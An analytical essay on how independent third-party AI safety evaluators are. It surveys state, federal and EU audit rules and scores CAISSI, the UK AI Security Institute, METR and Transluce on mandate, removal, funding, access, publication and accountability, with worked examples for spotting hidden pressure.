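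Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Senate's text of the bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need and requires them to list their staff and any conflicts of interest. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The developer also publishes the report, up to 30 days after receiving it, and may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why. State officials who ask for the report also get a redacted copy.

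The audit is also narrow, checking only whether the developer did what the law requires, which mostly means publishing a safety plan and following it. A company with a weak plan could pass honestly. The penalty for breaking the law is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so even the higher penalty is less than 0.6% of that revenue. Still, Illinois got further than New York, which dropped a similar audit requirement after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

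California's law provides for vetting evaluators but doesn't require anyone to hire them. It gives the Government Operations Agency until 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and "lapses in cybersecurity", among other grounds. It should distinguish between cybersecurity lapses, because if a stolen key like METR's could end an evaluator's designation, evaluators would have a reason to keep quiet about such incidents. An earlier version of the bill would have created a separate commission to set standards, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the final law gives the work to an existing agency under the governor.

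From 2029, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with California law on AI to join a public register. It protects auditors' employees who report misconduct, and gives an auditor written notice and a chance to respond before the agency removes it from the register. Legislators weakened the rule on changing jobs. An earlier draft barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final text only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends.

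Connecticut's trial programme leaves the most discretion to the evaluators and the official who oversees them. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the state will approve up to five IVOs for a trial that ends in 2031. Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, a choice that, under the democratic objection, unelected experts should not make. The state has to approve the proposal, but a company could still look for the IVO with the easiest definition. Companies also benefit from passing because they can use the result as evidence if a private party sues them over an injury or damage.

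The commissioner can revoke an IVO's approval "in the commissioner's discretion" on several grounds. Some are sensible, such as harm from a verified model that exposes a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. Another is that the IVO's participation is no longer "in the public interest". A commissioner who disliked an IVO's findings could use that ground to remove it, much as a president might use a weak charge to remove a central banker. The section doesn't guarantee the IVO a hearing first.

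Congress has not passed a federal law. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that by 4 December the bill was one of three major proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER AI Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

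The Commerce Department also houses the government's own AI testing centre, whose troubles show that offices there have little protection from the administration. If the department could withdraw licences freely, a private evaluator would depend on the same officials, even if it took no money from them. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary at will, so Congress would need to protect the licence itself.

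The EU's code has one of the broadest definitions of independence, but also one of the broadest exemptions from outside evaluation. Companies that sign the code can skip outside evaluation if their model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The code suggests searching through a public call lasting 20 working days, but a company that offered too little money or access might well find nobody. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission can fine companies that break the AI Act, the law behind the code, and can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model.

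None of the laws in force takes the choice of evaluator away from the company, as a pooled fund would. The rules on removal need work too. An evaluator should lose its licence only for listed reasons, after a hearing, and by the decision of someone other than a minister. It should also have a right of appeal to a court. Removal should not stop a report already under way unless the evaluator faked its results or can't keep dangerous material secret. Otherwise a government that can't edit a report could block it by suspending the evaluator's licence before publication.

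## Assessing whether an evaluator is independent: a worked comparison

A hospital manager who has to decide about a model today can't wait for legislators to settle who may audit it. She can judge the evaluator herself in five steps:

1. List who gains from each possible finding.
2. Collect the texts that govern the evaluator's work.
3. Score six protections from 0 to 2.
4. Look for signs that someone has put pressure on the evaluator in practice.
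5. Decide how far to rely on its clean reports and its warnings.

### Who gains, and what the texts say

Developers usually want reassuring findings, but other interests are easier to miss. Britain's AI minister has said that the UK AI Security Institute will help direct the country's $675 million Sovereign AI fund, according to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*. If the fund backed a company on the institute's advice, a harsh report on that company's model would embarrass both the minister and the institute.

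Transluce's donors may have conflicting interests. In 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Anthropic employees who hold shares in the company could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI, which Transluce is now assessing. Nobody has shown that a donor tried to influence Transluce, but if one did, the pressure would not necessarily favour OpenAI.

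The documents to collect for a government institute are its statute or charter, its budget and any rules on publication. For a private evaluator, they are its contract with the developer (or a published summary), its conflict-of-interest policy and its list of funders. A missing document also matters. The UK institute, for example, has no statute.

### Six protections and how to score them

In these tests, "they" means people or organisations with both a stake in the findings and some power over the evaluator, such as a minister, a developer or its staff, or a large donor.

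| Protection | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | They choose the subjects and can quietly drop one | They can narrow the subjects, but the evaluator can tell readers | The evaluator chooses, within limits fixed before testing |
| Removal | They can dismiss the evaluator's head without a listed cause | They can't easily dismiss the head, but can end the work or let it lapse | The work can end early only for listed causes that someone else establishes |
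| Money | They supply more than half and can stop within a year | They supply between a tenth and half, or have committed the money for several years | They supply less than a tenth |
| Access | The evaluator gets only what customers can buy | It gets more, but the developer can refuse or withdraw it | It has a right to whatever the test needs until the report appears |
| Publication | They can keep a whole finding from readers | They can remove evidence but not the finding, and the evaluator can say so | The evaluator publishes on a set date and leaves out only dangerous details |
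| Accountability | No outside body has the job of checking its work | One does, but can't penalise carelessness | One does and can, without changing a finding |

### Scores for four evaluators

| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 0: the administration can redefine its work | 0: ministers can change its priorities | 1: Anthropic dropped a planned check, and METR said so | 1: OpenAI limits what it sees, and Transluce can report refusals |
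| Removal | 0: the government fired a director within days | 1: ministers don't normally dismiss civil servants, but can merge the institute | 1: Anthropic can end the arrangement but can't dismiss METR's head | 1: the pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI approves the staff |
| Money | 0: the government pays | 0: its ministry pays and can cut the budget | Not known: no fees, but free tokens of unknown value | 1: AI company employees gave 38% of its 2025 revenue |
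| Access | 1: it has tested unreleased models, but no statute entitles it to them | 1: the same | 1: nearly what Anthropic's own risk teams get, while Anthropic allows it | 1: raw reasoning and internal tests, at OpenAI's discretion |
| Publication | 0: its safety reports have stopped appearing | Not known: who must approve a report | 1: Anthropic removed most of the key evidence but not the conclusions | 0: no results on internal-only models |
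| Accountability | 1: Congress can question it but can't discipline its staff | 1: MPs can question it, but only the government can act | 0: no inspector reviews its work | 0: its full report goes only to OpenAI's own committee |

METR's score for money is unknown because it uses tokens, or credits for running AI models, from AI companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR mostly used Anthropic's free tokens for data analysis in the autumn assessment. But it also uses company tokens for its research and engineering, so losing them would hurt more than one assessment. METR could settle the question by publishing the value of the tokens and the share of its income that comes from people with a stake in AI companies.

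METR gets 1 for publication despite the heavy redactions, because Anthropic has no veto over its reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Under Transluce's agreement, readers may never learn that a finding about an internal model exists.

A British MP has tried to make METR more accountable. After Anthropic refused to give his committee the unredacted November report, Byrne (2026) wrote again on 4 December and asked for a confidential copy within a week. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that this did not justify withholding them from a committee. If Anthropic agrees, the MPs could compare METR's conclusions with its evidence. However, this would be a one-time check of one report, and the MPs may need expert help to understand it.

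### Average or weakest item

| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the known scores | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Average if unknown scores are 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average if unknown scores are 2 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Weakest item | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weakest item, leaving out accountability | 0 | 0 | 1, or 0 if money scores 0 | 0 |

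METR has the highest average score, followed by Transluce, the UK institute and CAISI. When ranked by their lowest score, all four tie at zero. METR's only known zero is for accountability. Unlike gaps in the other protections, a lack of accountability doesn't give anyone a way to suppress a finding, though it lets careless work go unnoticed. If accountability is left out, the other three still tie at zero, and METR ranks first if its funding turns out to score at least 1.

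The average can badly mislead when being blocked at one point is enough to stop a finding. An evaluator that scored 2 on everything except publication would average 1.67, even if a minister could block its reports and so suppress every bad result. The index that Cukierman and colleagues built for central banks has the same weakness, because a strong rule on lending can make up for a governor whom the government can dismiss at will.

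Judging evaluators by their weakest item can also mislead. Suppose an unfavorable finding has to get past five points: mandate, removal, money, access and publication. One evaluator has a 90% chance of getting it past each point. Another has a 70% chance at one point and is certain to get it past the other four. The first ranks higher on its weakest item, but its small risks add up, so its finding reaches readers only 59% of the time, compared with 70% for the second.

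A sensible compromise is to use the weakest item to decide which evaluators' clean reports need outside support, and the average to compare the evaluators that pass. The scores should also depend on the decision being made. OpenAI's ban on publishing results covers only internal models, so a hospital manager buying a released model could reasonably give Transluce 1 for publication. That raises its average to 0.83, just above METR's 0.80, and removes its only zero on an item other than accountability. Counting donations from OpenAI's employees but not from its rival's would also raise the average to 0.83. These differences are too small to decide whom to believe.

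### What the published frameworks do

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published its AEF-1 standard in December 2025. Adan and colleagues describe it as a way to check whether a particular evaluation met minimum conditions for access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. The standard also requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. As under the weakest-item rule, doing well on one condition doesn't excuse failing another.

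AEF-1 applies to evaluators that already have enough access to be worth assessing. Adan and colleagues look at an earlier stage, asking who controls the evaluation's design and the computing, data, money and model access it depends on. They treat each condition for independence as necessary, so their framework doesn't average them either, but gives a diagnosis. For example, an evaluator that designs good tests but needs someone else's computers to run them is in "dependent innovation", which more staff training won't fix.

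Adan and colleagues treat funding more leniently than the test used here does. They count a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls, because the donor can't withdraw it during the funded period, and they count computing credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. This is reasonable for a single project, but a donor can decline to renew, which matters more for an organisation that wants to be operating in five years. They also say that their framework doesn't cover legal protection for auditors, so it would miss much of the difference between a director who can be dismissed at will and one who can't.

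The organisations being judged have written some of these standards. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In September 2026 the forum published an open letter, signed by more than 200 people, on the conditions for embedding evaluators in AI companies. One condition is that companies should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the forum's members share funders and staff with one another and with the industry. His examples include Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board, is its former chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

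Shared people and funders make agreement between evaluators weaker evidence. If METR and Transluce both cleared a model, that would count for less than two separate confirmations. None of the six scores would show this, because each looks at one evaluator at a time. The overlap doesn't make AEF-1's conditions wrong, and specialists are the obvious people to write a first draft.

### Signs of hidden pressure

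The scores mostly describe what rules and contracts allow, so the manager also needs to look at what has happened in practice. Each of the following signs can have an innocent explanation.

**Departures after bad news.** CAISSI lost two directors between April and July 2026, but nobody has publicly linked either departure to a particular finding. A fair test compares departures in the months after unwelcome reports with departures at other times. Departures at the company being evaluated count too, as when OpenAI fired the employee who had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators.

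A delayed report is suspicious mainly when unfavorable reports run later than favorable ones. METR's team finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October and published on 5 November, which left little time for a dispute over wording. Evaluators without fixed publication dates, such as CAISSI, can't be late, so readers can't use delays to judge their independence.

Apollo Research says that OpenAI narrowed the scope of their four-month pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Readers know this because Apollo insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. An evaluator without that right could publish a report on the remaining work without mentioning what was cut. The manager should therefore keep the original announcement and check which of its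 questions the final report answers.

**Results just inside a threshold.** If the minister's limit for break-ins is 10%, a model that succeeds in two of twenty trials just passes. Whatever the model's true break-in rate, the chance of exactly two successes is at most 29%. If ten of an evaluator's twelve reports gave that result, the odds against it happening by chance would be at least 7,000 to 1. A single result near a threshold is much weaker evidence. Brinsa emphasizes METR's figure of 1.97, just under the factor of 2 that Anthropic said it had not reached, but some honestly measured figures will always fall close to a round number.

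**Divergence from outside measurements.** Argentina's official inflation figures failed this test, but a difference in method can also cause a gap. METR's estimate for Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.4 after METR included other developers' models. METR said that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An evaluator is more credible if it explains a gap before anyone complains than if it ignores the gap.

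Redaction statements are also worth following over time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it noted. By November, Anthropic was redacting most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Either the company had become more protective, or METR had reached more sensitive material. The two reports also addressed different questions, so the change is a reason to read the next statement carefully, but it is not yet evidence of pressure.

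### Fifteen reports without a serious fault

A long run of clean reports can also be a sign of pressure. Suppose other evaluators find a serious fault in 20% of their assessments, and Wexcombe has found none in 15. An unpressured evaluator with the same 20% rate would have about a 3.5% chance (0.8^15) of finding none in 15 assessments.

It would be a mistake to conclude that there is a 96.5% chance that someone is pressuring Wexcombe. The models it tested might be safer. If only 5% of them had a serious fault, an honest evaluator would find none in 15 about 46% of the time. What the manager should believe also depends on how likely she thought each explanation was before she saw the reports:

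| Explanation | Her belief before | Chance of 15 clean reports | Her belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wexcombe is honest and 20% of models are faulty | 60% | 3.5% | 8% |
| Wexcombe is honest and 5% of models are faulty | 30% | 46% | 53% |
| Wexcombe hides every serious fault | 10% | 100% | 38% |

Her suspicion of Wexcombe should rise from 10% to 38%, but safer models are still the most likely explanation. She should be even more cautious about suspecting Wexcombe if she noticed it only because of its clean run. Among 30 honest evaluators with a 20% rate, about one would have such a run by luck.

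Retesting the same models will do much more than further clean reports from Wexcombe to show whether the models are safer or the evaluator is afraid to report faults. An unconnected evaluator that repeated all 15 assessments on saved copies would find three or more serious faults about 60% of the time if the true rate were 20%, but only about 4% of the time if it were 5%.

The manager can also look at Wexcombe's results on models whose developers have no hold over it, such as models anyone can download. If it still finds faults in a fifth of those and none in Orrin's, a general improvement in model safety can't be the reason, although Orrin's models might be unusually good. If Wexcombe stopped finding faults in Orrin's models when a new generation came out, that suggests the models improved, but if it stopped after a change of director or a new contract, that suggests pressure.

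Wexcombe's tests might also have gone out of date, in which case even honest staff would produce clean reports. Retesting by someone else would reveal the faults but not why Wexcombe's reports left them out. To find out why, a reviewer needs the test logs and drafts. If the logs record a fault that the report omits, the tests were good enough to detect it and it was dropped afterwards.

Earlier versions of a report can serve the same purpose. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk in March, it published its reviews of both the February and March versions, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. It did the same in May with its review of another Anthropic report, the one whose conclusion it had found inadequately supported. Readers can therefore see what changed after Anthropic responded and judge whether new evidence justified the changes. Because METR has published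 criticisms, it also lacks the unbroken record of favorable reviews that this test would flag.

### Deciding how far to rely on a report

Independence matters less when readers can check the evidence themselves. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. She worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and thinks a careful reader of that report can form an interpretation "about as good as" hers. She admits that redactions and limited staff make complete openness impossible. METR's November report on Anthropic falls well short of her ideal.

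A high score doesn't make an evaluator competent either. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

With those limits in mind, the manager could treat a competent evaluator's clean reports as follows:

| Scores, leaving out accountability | Unexplained signs of pressure | What to do with a clean report |
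|---|---|---|
| No zeros | None | Rely on it, within the limits the evaluator states |
| At least one zero | None | Look for support from an unconnected evaluator |
| No zeros | One or more | Ask the evaluator to explain, and wait if the decision can wait |
| At least one zero | One or more | Leave the estimate of risk roughly where it was |

She should count an unknown score as zero until someone fills it in. She should therefore look for other evidence to support a clean report from the UK institute, despite its good publishing record. She should do the same for a clean report from METR until METR publishes more about its funding. Because of CAISSI's silence, its next reassuring report would belong in the bottom row unless it explained the gap. She should take a warning from any of them seriously, unless the list from step 1 shows that someone with power over the evaluator wanted a warning.

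Scores for independence should also lapse when the terms between evaluator and developer change. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar for audit findings, which they want to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, because an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. If the new agreement lets Transluce publish results on internal models, its score of zero for publication will no longer apply. Transluce is writing its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the next one.
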